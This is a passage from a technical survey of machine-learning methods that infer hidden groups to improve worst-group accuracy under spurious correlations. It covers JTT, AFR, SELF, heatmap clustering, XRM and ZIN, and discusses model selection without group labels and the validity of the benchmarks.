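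Several methods use such differences in place of group labels on the training set, although most still tune their settings on a validation set with group labels. They then reweight much as they would with known groups, so the result depends mainly on how closely the model's behaviour matches the groups.

### Errors of a first model

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) treats a model's error on an example as a sign that the example belongs to a minority group. The method, JTT, has three steps.

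1. Train a first model f₁ by ERM for T passes through the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set, E = {i : f₁(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}.
3. Train a second model, with each example in the error set counting λ times:

min_θ λ Σ_{i∈E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i∉E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

With λ = 1, the second model is an ordinary ERM model. In practice, JTT repeats each example of the error set λ times in every pass instead of multiplying its loss.

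JTT assumes that a model with limited training first fits the examples on which the confounder agrees with the label, so the number of passes T matters. With the usual settings, the first model would fit nearly every training image and leave the error set almost empty. After too few passes, the error set contains much of the training data. On Waterbirds, the second model had a high WGA when T was between 40 and 60, and a lower WGA outside that range.

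Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check what the error set contained. Their figures for Waterbirds imply a set of about 257 images, with this composition:

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |

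The error set contains 87.5 percent of the smallest group but only about 37 percent of the landbirds on water. More than half of it consists of waterbirds on water, which are not a minority group. Waterbirds are the rarer class, and the first model apparently learns them less well on any background. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, WGA fell from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. JTT therefore corrects class imbalance as well as confounding. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group hardly changed WGA (86.0 percent). This fits Hill and colleagues' finding that such methods work by improving the group balance.

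Errors match the groups much less closely on MultiNLI, where the worst group makes up 1.0 percent of the training data and only 2.2 percent of the error set.

JTT also depends on keeping the error set fixed. When the researchers recomputed it every 10 or 20 passes while training the second model, WGA on Waterbirds was 77.1 and 72.1 percent respectively, compared with 88.6 percent for every 50 passes. CVaR DRO, an older method, changes its selection at every step because it minimises the mean loss on whichever fraction of the examples currently has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, its selection at times included only 20 percent of the worst group, and its WGA was 75.9 percent. A likely reason is that examples drop out of the selection as soon as the model has fitted them, and so lose the weight that made the model fit them.

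### Confidence and disagreement on held-out data

A first model that fits its training data perfectly still makes errors on new examples, and it makes more of them in the minority groups. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) relies on this and needs no early stopping in its first stage. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a model by ERM on 80 percent of the training data and hold out the rest. They then retrain the last layer on the held-out examples with the weights

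μᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γ p̂ⱼ).

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability the first model gives to example i's correct class, and β(y) is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. The setting γ controls how strongly low confidence raises the weight. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the original one, so that improving performance on the minority groups does not reduce it too much on the others.

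The table below gives the weights for three invented waterbirds. They belong to the same class, so β cancels.

| Held-out image | p̂ | Weight, γ = 0 | Weight, γ = 4 | Weight, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, clearly visible | 0.95 | 0.333 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| Waterbird on water, half hidden | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.163 | 0.018 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.810 | 0.982 |

For γ = 4, the three exponentials are e^−3.8 = 0.022, e^−2 = 0.135 and e^−0.4 = 0.670. They sum to 0.828, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights. The bird on land counts 30 times as much as the clearly visible bird on water. But the half-hidden bird counts six times as much as the clearly visible one, although both belong to the same group, because a poor view raises the weight just as a misleading background does.

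A larger γ also concentrates the weight on fewer examples. The effective sample size, 1/Σμᵢ², is 3 for γ = 0, about 1.5 for γ = 4 and barely above 1 for γ = 10.

On Waterbirds, the weights came close to balancing the groups. With γ = 4.4, every group received between 15 and 31 percent of the total weight. AFR reached a WGA of 90.4 percent. It took on average 6 percent longer than ERM, whereas JTT took about three times as long as ERM. All values of γ from 0 to 30 improved on ERM. The improvement at γ = 0 comes from β, since the smallest group belongs to the rarer class.

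No value of γ balanced the groups on CelebA. The second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst one, so it receives far more weight in total. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to compute the most balanced weights possible from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but these weights did not balance the groups either. Retraining the last layer with balanced weights gave a WGA of up to 86 percent, compared with 82.0 percent for AFR. The representation therefore allowed a better result, but the predictions and class labels did not contain enough information about the groups.

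Disagreement between two models can replace errors as the signal. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, compare the fully trained model f with an earlier copy g, saved before training ended. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), chooses the n examples from the held-out set X on which the two outputs differ most:

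D = argmax_{S⊆X, |S|=n} Σ_{x∈S} c(f(x), g(x)).

The cost c is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y f_y ln(f_y/g_y), which is zero when both models give the same class probabilities. If the early model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.1 and the final model gives it 0.7, the divergence is 0.7 ln 7 + 0.3 ln(1/3) = 1.03. Only the selected examples, sometimes as few as 20, need class labels. SELF then continues training the last layer on these examples, with the classes balanced.

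Selecting examples by disagreement treats mislabelled examples differently from selecting them by error. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" produces a high loss, but no disagreement if both models confidently classify it as a landbird. But SELF also misses a true minority example if both models get it wrong with the same confidence.

LaBonte and colleagues tested both kinds of selection, along with a random one. The table lists WGA in percent.

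| Last layer trained on | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out data, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Random selection | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Highest loss under the final model | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Highest loss under the early model | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Disagreement of early and final model | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

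Selecting examples by disagreement worked well on all four datasets, whereas selecting them by loss failed on CivilComments. JTT assumes that the early model does worst on the minority groups, but on CivilComments worst-group accuracy falls during training. Selection by disagreement does not require this assumption. LaBonte and colleagues prove, for a linear last layer and under simplifying conditions, that the two models disagree more on minority examples regardless of which one relies more on the confounder.

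The random selection did about as well as disagreement on Waterbirds and slightly better on CivilComments. On CelebA, the two were within 4 points of each other, though the random selection's results varied widely between runs. Much of the gain on these datasets therefore comes from balancing the classes and, on Waterbirds, from the better-balanced held-out data. MultiNLI provides the clearest evidence that the choice of examples matters.

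### Clusters of features and heatmaps

Clustering uses more of the information inside the network than an error or a confidence value, which reduces each example to a single number. GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), trains a model by ERM and clusters its representations φ(x) of all the examples. It then runs Group DRO with the clusters as groups.

GEORGE assumes that each hidden subclass follows its own Gaussian distribution in the feature space, so its examples form a cloud around a centre. Its clusters will not match the groups if the representation varies more with something else, such as the bird's pose. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, argue that raw features mix information that matters for the prediction with information that does not. They therefore cluster heatmaps instead, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output.

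Their heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit with relevance 3 receives contributions of 4 and 2 from two other units, they get relevances of 2 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the class score.

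Delzer and Bender added a watermark to photographs of faces, usually making it bolder on smiling faces, and trained a classifier to recognise the smiling ones. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark, and for some smiling faces the classifier did not use the shape of the mouth at all.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time doesn't show how often a model relies on the watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts large numbers of heatmaps by similarity.

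1. Compute a heatmap hᵢ for every image and reduce it to a coarser grid.
2. Connect each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours with the similarity sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), and set all other similarities to 0.
3. Form the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the similarities and the diagonal matrix D contains the sum of each row of S.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of L that belong to its smallest eigenvalues, and use their entries as new coordinates for the heatmaps.
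5. Cluster these coordinates with a standard algorithm such as k-means.

A small invented example shows why the eigenvectors separate the clusters. Suppose that heatmaps 1 and 2 highlight the water and heatmaps 3 and 4 the bird, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. The vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are eigenvectors for the eigenvalue 0, so the first two heatmaps get the coordinates (1, 0) and the other two get (0, 1). If the similarity between the pairs is 0.1 instead of 0, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The large gap after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters.

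In the original version of SpRAy, a person identified the clusters by inspecting the results. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added two-dimensional maps of the coordinates to make inspection easier. In Delzer and Bender's example, which uses handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, the map shows two distinct clusters, one for images that the model classified by colour and one for those it classified by shape.

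ExMap uses this analysis to generate group labels automatically. It computes heatmaps for validation images without group labels, clusters them all together and chooses the number of clusters from the gap between the eigenvalues. Each combination of class and cluster becomes a group, and DFR or JTT uses these groups in place of the true ones. With DFR, ExMap achieved a higher WGA than GEORGE on every dataset compared. It also outperformed DFR with true group labels on Waterbirds and came within 2 to 8 percent of it on the other datasets. A simpler clustering algorithm also gave reasonable results, which suggests that the heatmaps matter more than the clustering method.

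Heatmap clustering assumes that the model relies on visibly different parts of the image in different groups. It may fail if the model relies on the background in every image, because all heatmaps then highlight the background and may not distinguish land from water. It also has trouble with confounders that cover the same pixels as the core feature, such as the staining of a tissue sample. For such cases, Delzer and Bender recommend relevance values from deeper layers, where the network often represents overlapping features separately.

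Small groups cause a further problem, because every image in a group of k or fewer must have at least one of its k nearest neighbours in another group. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly with severe imbalance and with complex features, which limits its use for correcting a model.

### Searching for the confounder's direction

A method can also look for the confounder in the representation without assigning examples to groups. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts its search from pairs of examples that belong to different classes but get the same prediction. Whatever leads the model to predict the same class for both examples cannot be what distinguishes their classes.

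Let v = φ(x) be the representation of an example, with D numbers, and let A be a D × K matrix whose columns span a small subspace. The matrix

P_A = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

projects v onto this subspace, which means that it keeps only the part of v that lies within it. Zheng and colleagues call the projection a prediction shortcut if the last layer, given only P_A v, still makes the same prediction for both examples.

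Suppose a representation has two values: a background value, which is 2 for water, and a bird value, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The last layer computes background + 0.5 × bird and predicts "waterbird" if the result is positive. On water, the waterbird scores 2.5 and the landbird 1.5, so the model predicts "waterbird" for both. With only the background value, both score 2 and the predictions stay the same, so the background meets the definition of a shortcut. With only the bird value, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The model now classifies the landbird correctly, so the bird value is not a shortcut.

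ShortcutProbe learns A from a held-out probe set by minimising the loss of the projected representations with respect to the predicted class, plus a term η‖P_A v − v‖² that keeps the projections close to the original representations. It then retrains the last layer to minimise, up to a constant factor, the ratio L_ori / L_spu, where L_ori is the loss on the full representations and L_spu is the loss on the projections, both with respect to the true classes. The ratio is small when the last layer classifies correctly from the full representation but fails from the shortcut alone.

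The size K of the subspace needs tuning. If K is too small, the subspace can't contain the confounder. If K = D, the projection changes nothing, so the two losses are equal and their ratio provides no signal for training the last layer.

The method assumes that the feature shared by a correctly and an incorrectly classified example is a confounder. Label errors can break this assumption. If a landbird is mislabelled "waterbird" and the model recognises it as a landbird, the correct prediction counts as an error. The features that this bird shares with other landbirds are the core features, and retraining would discourage the model from using them. The probe set may make this more likely, because Zheng and colleagues fill it with examples on which the model is confident.

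*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, which uses weights like those of AFR. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p̂ᵢ)) and computes the k directions in which the weighted representations vary most. It then keeps the original last layer and adds to the class scores a correction that can use only these directions. On Waterbirds, this correction gave a WGA of 90.1 percent, compared with 82.0 percent for retraining the entire last layer. MARLA assumes that the model's failures lie in a few directions, and it cannot recover a core feature that is missing from the representation.

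### Late confounders and wrong labels

Inference from a first model works best if the model learns the confounder well before the core feature. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested what happens when the model learns the confounder later. They built two versions of SpuCoSun, an image dataset with four classes and 16 groups. The network learns the confounder early in one version and later in the other, where its appearance varies more, but still before the core feature in both. The table gives WGA in percent after tuning on validation data with group labels.

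| Method | Confounder learned early | Confounder learned late |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| JTT | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Group balancing with true labels | 64.4 | 69.9 |

SPARE and EIIL also infer groups from a first model. JTT and SPARE had lower worst-group accuracy when the confounder came late, but EIIL did not. Group balancing, which uses the true group labels, improved by 5.5 points on the late version, so that dataset was not harder in itself. JTT was 0.9 points behind group balancing on the early version and 14.1 points behind on the late one. EIIL was level with group balancing on the early version and 4.0 points behind on the late one, though its early-version results varied by about 3 points between runs.

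JTT's early stopping is a plausible explanation. If the first model stops training before it has learned the confounder, it misclassifies generally difficult examples in all groups. If it trains longer, it may start to learn the core feature as well as the confounder, or to memorise the minority examples. AFR trains its first model to convergence and might be less affected, but the study did not include it.

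Wrong labels cause problems even when the model learns the confounder early. Suppose 1 percent of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds are mislabelled as waterbirds. These 35 images look like members of the smallest group, which has only 56 real members. The first model gives their recorded class a very low probability, so AFR assigns them some of the highest weights. Gourabathina and colleagues name noisy labels, poisoned data and badly calibrated probabilities as weaknesses of MARLA for the same reason. Correctly labelled but very difficult examples also get high weights. When LaBonte and colleagues selected examples by their loss, the retrained last layer classified very few of them correctly, and in some cases on MultiNLI it classified none correctly.

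### Worst-group accuracy without training group labels

Gourabathina and colleagues compared recent methods under two tuning rules. They chose settings either by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, or by WGA on validation data with labels for all groups. The table gives test WGA in percent.

| Method | Tuned by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
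| ERM | worst class | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| JTT | worst class | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 65.1 |
| SELF | worst class | 77.4 | 43.6 | 36.9 | 20.9 |
| DPE | worst class | 91.0 | 81.9 | 69.9 | 69.3 |
| MARLA | worst class | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| JTT | group labels | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| AFR | group labels | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 | 73.4 |
| CnC | group labels | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 | not given |
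| GIC | group labels | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 | not given |
| MARLA | group labels | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 | 69.6 |

DPE trains an ensemble of classifiers on top of the network, and GIC infers the groups by comparing datasets. CnC (Correct-n-Contrast) starts like JTT, but its second model learns similar representations for examples of the same class that the first model classified differently. The values for DPE, CnC, GIC and AFR, and those for JTT with group labels, come from the original papers. Gourabathina and colleagues produced the other values, so they may have tuned the competing methods less carefully than MARLA.

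The best results on Waterbirds are within a point of the 91.4 percent that Group DRO reaches with training group labels. On MultiNLI, the best method in the table is 4.3 points behind Group DRO. CnC and GIC lead clearly on CelebA. CnC's lead agrees with the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, since CnC does more than reweight examples by the first model's predictions.

Inferring groups from a model's failures can also do harm when ERM has few of them. Gourabathina and colleagues included GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome in which some age and sex groups are underrepresented. ERM had a WGA of 93.3 percent on these data. With tuning by the worst class, JTT reached 67.2 percent, AFR 52.7 and SELF 46.7, while MARLA reached 94.2. AFR and SELF varied by about 14 points between runs, much less than their gap to ERM. The low-confidence examples were probably patients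 whose outcome is hard to predict in any group, and giving them extra weight made predictions worse for the other patients.

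## What still requires outside information: model selection and identifiability

JTT and AFR train without group labels, but their best published results come from the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

The table shows where six methods use such labels. The last one, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), edits images until the model changes its prediction, then a teacher (a person or another model) judges whether the true class has changed too.

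| Method | Group labels on the training set | Group labels on the reweighting set | Group labels on the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | yes, on every example | no such set | yes, for tuning and early stopping |
| DFR | no | yes, to balance the groups | yes, to choose the penalty |
| JTT | no | no such set | yes, to choose T and λ |
| AFR | no | no, weights come from the first model | yes, to choose γ and the penalty |
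| ShortcutProbe | no | no | no, uses worst-class accuracy |
| CFKD | no | no such set | no, uses the teacher's verdicts (feedback accuracy) |

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) objects that using validation group labels defeats the purpose of inferring groups. A small set of group-labeled examples is enough to retrain a last layer, so anyone who has such a set could train on it instead of only tuning on it. The published results support this objection, since DFR has a higher WGA than JTT and AFR on all four standard benchmarks. However, tuning may need far fewer labels than training. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF still performs well with 1 percent of the usual validation group labels, although a WGA measured on so few examples is noisy.

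### Why average accuracy selects the confounded model

Without group labels, the obvious score for comparing models is average accuracy on the validation set. If that set has the same mix of groups as the training set, the score weights the groups just as the ERM loss does. On CelebA, 182 of the 19,867 validation images show blond men. Raising a model's accuracy on them by 10 percentage points adds only 0.09 points to its average accuracy, and a loss of a tenth of a point on everyone else cancels the gain. Robust models usually lose more than that. For example, DFR's average accuracy on CelebA was 4 points below ERM's.

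Early stopping has the same problem, because it means choosing among copies of a model saved during training. So does the choice of λ in JTT. A larger λ improves accuracy on the examples in the error set and lowers it on the others, so selecting by average accuracy will tend to favour a λ close to 1, the value at which JTT is ordinary ERM.

This problem is hard to see on Waterbirds because its validation set balances the backgrounds within each class. The background-only model scores 50 percent there, so average accuracy is enough to detect it, but the dataset's creators could balance the backgrounds only because they knew the confounder.

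In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, covering 20 methods and 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points of test WGA each rule loses relative to an oracle that always stops at the best WGA. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays grouped by the patients' race and gender.

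| Stop at the | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| highest mean accuracy over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| smallest accuracy gap between classes | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| highest average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Idrissi and colleagues had already found losses of more than 20 points when average accuracy decided the model selection.

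### Worst-class accuracy

When Yang and colleagues chose all settings by worst-class accuracy, worst-group accuracy (WGA) was on average less than 2 points lower than when they chose them using validation group labels.

The likely reason is that the worst group often belongs to a rare class. Blond men make up 0.9 percent of the CelebA validation set but 6.0 percent of its blond people, so an improvement on them raises the accuracy of their class more than six times as much as it raises overall accuracy. The rule also excludes models that perform poorly on the rare class as a whole.

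Worst-class accuracy does not help with model selection when the confounder affects all classes alike. On a Waterbirds validation set with the same group proportions as the training set, a model that uses only the background would be 95.0 percent accurate on both landbirds and waterbirds. A model that uses only the bird and errs on 6 percent of every group would be 94 percent accurate on both, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would favor the background-only model.

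The average loss is small, but later experiments found large losses in some cases. On GRACE, the heart-patient registry where AFR and JTT fell far below ERM, Gourabathina and colleagues raised AFR's WGA from 52.7 to 87.6 percent and JTT's from 67.2 to 90.2 by tuning with labels for all groups instead of by worst-class accuracy. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, the same change shifted both methods' WGA by about a point or less but raised CVaR DRO's from 38.3 to 76.2. These comparisons are more informative than those on the standard benchmarks, where JTT's results with and without group labels come from different experimental setups. The results without labels match Yang and colleagues' to the decimal, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

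One way to avoid the problem is to leave little to tune. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on class-balanced held-out data with a fixed penalty, and used no group labels, even for model selection. On average over the four standard benchmarks, their method reached 94 percent of DFR's WGA, compared with 76 percent without class balancing.

Zheng and colleagues chose ShortcutProbe's settings by worst-class accuracy. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8 percent on Waterbirds, 83.4 on CelebA and 74.3 on MultiNLI, while DFR with class labels in place of group labels reached 90.3, 72.2 and 72.6. The comparison with JTT is less reliable because the 86.7 percent listed for it on Waterbirds matches the result Liu and colleagues published after tuning with group labels.

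Incomplete group labels can mislead too. Gourabathina and colleagues tuned methods on CivilComments with labels for a single identity, such as "Black" or "Muslim", and measured WGA over all identities. AFR's WGA was about 38 percent whichever identity they chose, 10 points below ERM's. They also prove that, for Group DRO, any set of groups contains at least one whose omission either leaves ERM already optimal for the remaining groups or permits a solution that is worse than ERM on the omitted group. The proof doesn't show how often this happens or how large the harm is.

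### Inferring groups for the validation set as well

XRM (cross-risk minimisation), from Pezeshki and colleagues, infers groups for both the training and validation sets, so tuning can use the inferred groups. It trains two networks, called twins, and takes about as long as one ERM run.

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one twin on each, so that every example is new to one of the twins.
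2. During training, have each twin predict the examples it is not trained on. If it gives its predicted class the probability p, replace the example's current label by that prediction with probability (p − 1/c) · c/(c − 1), where c is the number of classes.
3. Choose the settings with which the most labels differ from the originals at the end.
4. Compare the twins' predictions with the original labels. Examples that at least one twin misclassifies form one environment and the rest form the other. Each combination of class and environment is a group.

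Suppose one twin has not trained on an image of a waterbird on land and predicts "landbird" for it with probability 0.9. With two classes, the image's label changes to "landbird" with probability (0.9 − 0.5) · 2 = 0.8. If it changes, the other twin trains on a label that agrees with the background and relies on the background more. Without these label changes, the twins would classify many minority examples correctly and place them in the wrong environment. At the start of training, the predicted probability is close to chance (1/c for c classes), so labels rarely change.

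The table gives WGA in percent for Group DRO with three sources of groups.

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human group labels | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Mean | 67.7 | 80.5 | 80.4 |

With Group DRO, the groups XRM inferred were practically as good as the human ones. They were less reliable with subsampling, which reached 44.6 percent on CivilComments with inferred groups and 71.1 percent with human labels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs without group labels, XRM separated planes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes from less typical images of planes and deer. XRM's developers reported all these results.

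### Two causal models with the same training data

XRM, like JTT, assumes that the feature a network learns most easily is the confounder. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that every method needs some assumption or outside information of this kind. Their example uses images of handwritten digits, each with a binary shape S, colour C and label Y. The training data pool two sources in equal parts.

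In one causal model, shape is the stable feature. The label equals the shape with probability 0.75 in both sources. The colour depends on the label and matches it with probability 0.8 in one source, 0.9 in the other, and 0.85 in the pooled data.

The other causal model swaps the roles of shape and colour. The label matches the colour with probability 0.85 in both sources, while the shape matches the label with probability 0.8 in one source and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 in the pooled data.

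| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Probability if shape is stable | Probability if colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375 |
| yes | no | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 | 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125 |
| no | yes | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 |
| no | no | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 | 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 |

The two models produce the same pooled data, so collecting more of it would not tell them apart, but they require opposite classifiers. Suppose that after deployment the unstable feature matches the label only 10 percent of the time. If shape is stable, a classifier that uses shape is right 75 percent of the time and one that uses colour 10 percent. If colour is stable, the colour classifier is right 85 percent of the time and the shape classifier 10 percent. A classifier that guesses at random whenever the two features disagree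 is right 42.5 percent of the time in the first case and 47.5 percent in the second.

Validation data from the same pool cannot identify the stable feature. The colour classifier has an accuracy of 85 percent on both classes and the shape classifier 75 percent, so selecting by average or worst-class accuracy favours colour, whichever feature is stable. A first model's errors do not help either. A model that has learned colour errs where colour and label disagree, and a method such as JTT then treats colour as the confounder, whether the stable feature is colour or shape.

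Lin and colleagues confirmed this with coloured digits. The table gives test accuracy in percent for methods including LfF (Learning from Failure) and IRM (invariant risk minimisation). LfF gives more weight to examples that a biased first model gets wrong. IRM is given the source of each image and learns features on which a single classifier is optimal in every source.

| Method | Sources known | Shape stable | Colour stable |
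|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the stable feature alone | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

In a similar test by Pezeshki and colleagues, XRM with Group DRO reached 71 percent when shape was the stable feature and 57 percent when colour was, while ERM reached 37 and 85 percent. When they swapped the strengths of the two correlations, XRM reached 82 and 40 percent. They accept the impossibility result and recommend XRM for problems where the model should ignore the feature it learns fastest.

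The ambiguity extends beyond this example. Lin and colleagues show that, for any data distribution in their setting, another causal model generates the same distribution but has some of the confounders as stable features. Inferring groups can still work on real data. In bird photographs, for example, the background is probably easier to learn than the bird, and methods that assume this do well. But the theorem implies that this assumption can't be verified from the inputs and class labels alone.

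### What breaks the tie

Knowing the source of each example resolves the digit case. If shape is stable, the label agrees with the shape in 75 percent of the images from either source, whereas its agreement with colour changes from 80 to 90 percent. ZIN turns this comparison into a penalty on the features Φ,

Σₖ [Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ)],

where Rₖ is source k's contribution to the average loss, ω is the classifier shared by all sources and ωₖ is one fitted to source k alone. With colour as the only feature, the best shared classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.423, and separate classifiers for the two sources lower it to 0.413. The penalty is therefore 0.010. With shape as the only feature, separate classifiers bring no improvement and the penalty is zero. The difference is small even in this clean example, so a finite sample may not reveal it when the sources are similar.

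When the sources are unknown, ZIN can learn a partition of the data from auxiliary information, such as the time or place of recording, by searching for the partition that makes the penalty largest. This works only if the auxiliary information tracks changes in the confounder.

Group labels break the tie differently. In the digit example, they supply the annotator's decision that colour is the confounder. Annotating the colour adds no new measurement, because both features are already visible in every image. A person who inspects clusters of heatmaps and recognises one as a watermark makes the same kind of decision after the model is trained.

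Edits known to preserve the label can also provide this information. If recolouring a digit leaves its correct label unchanged, colour cannot be the core feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates the impossibility result and proposes such edits as the missing side information. A person or an automatic check still has to decide whether the edit preserves the label, and a wrong decision gives false information about the core feature.

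### Whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

Choosing a method by its published WGA is also model selection, and it assumes that results carry over from one dataset to another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for different methods and found that they often do not carry over. The methods' rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA were only somewhat similar, and their results on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. DFR was best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++.

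They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others, and different methods must obtain different worst-group accuracies. Results should also agree most with those on benchmarks where the confounder causes a similar amount of difficulty. They measure that difficulty as

K = log [P(worst group | reweighted model) / P(worst group | ERM model)],

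which compares the probability that each model gives to the correct labels of the worst group's test examples. A large K means that discouraging the use of the confounder helps a great deal. K rose as expected when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy over groups | Spread of WGA over methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
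| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how strongly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, fails all three requirements, and MultiNLI fails the last.

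The conclusion about MultiNLI is open to doubt because K depends on how well reweighting works. A low value can mean that the confounder causes little difficulty or that reweighting failed to remove it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues raised WGA on MultiNLI by almost 12 points with Group DRO and early stopping, so groups do matter there. But Bell and colleagues obtained nearly the same values of K when they used Group DRO instead of simple reweighting. Each agreement score is also based on only a few benchmarks.

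The contrast between Waterbirds and NICO++ is weaker in other results from the same study. When Yang and colleagues withheld all group labels, DFR had the highest WGA on both datasets. The NICO++ rankings are also probably noisy, because several methods scored exactly 25.0 or 33.3 percent in every run, which suggests that the worst group contains very few test images.

Part of the disagreement arises simply because the datasets pose different problems. Some NICO++ groups have no training examples, and Yang and colleagues classify the main problem in MultiNLI as a rare attribute rather than a confounder. In their experiments, balancing the training of the last layer raised WGA by 8.1 percent relative to ERM on datasets dominated by a confounder and by 11.9 percent on those dominated by class imbalance. It did not help where an attribute was merely rare, and it slightly lowered WGA where test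 groups were missing from training. Yang and colleagues also caution against relying on WGA alone, because models with a higher WGA tended to have a lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for some class were wrong. In medical diagnosis, this could lead to more false alarms.

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute K for their own data and choose a method that does well on the benchmark with the most similar K. Computing K requires knowing which examples form the worst group, so this advice also depends on group labels.

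## How small groups limit reweighting

Even with correct group labels, a reweighting method can use only the existing examples. This limit is easy to miss on the standard benchmarks, where the smallest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds and more than a thousand examples in CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Delzer and Bender tested Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) on much smaller groups, to imitate medical and other high-stakes uses where data are scarce. Their typical training set has 800 images, with two majority groups of 392 and two minority groups of 8.

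### Effective sample size

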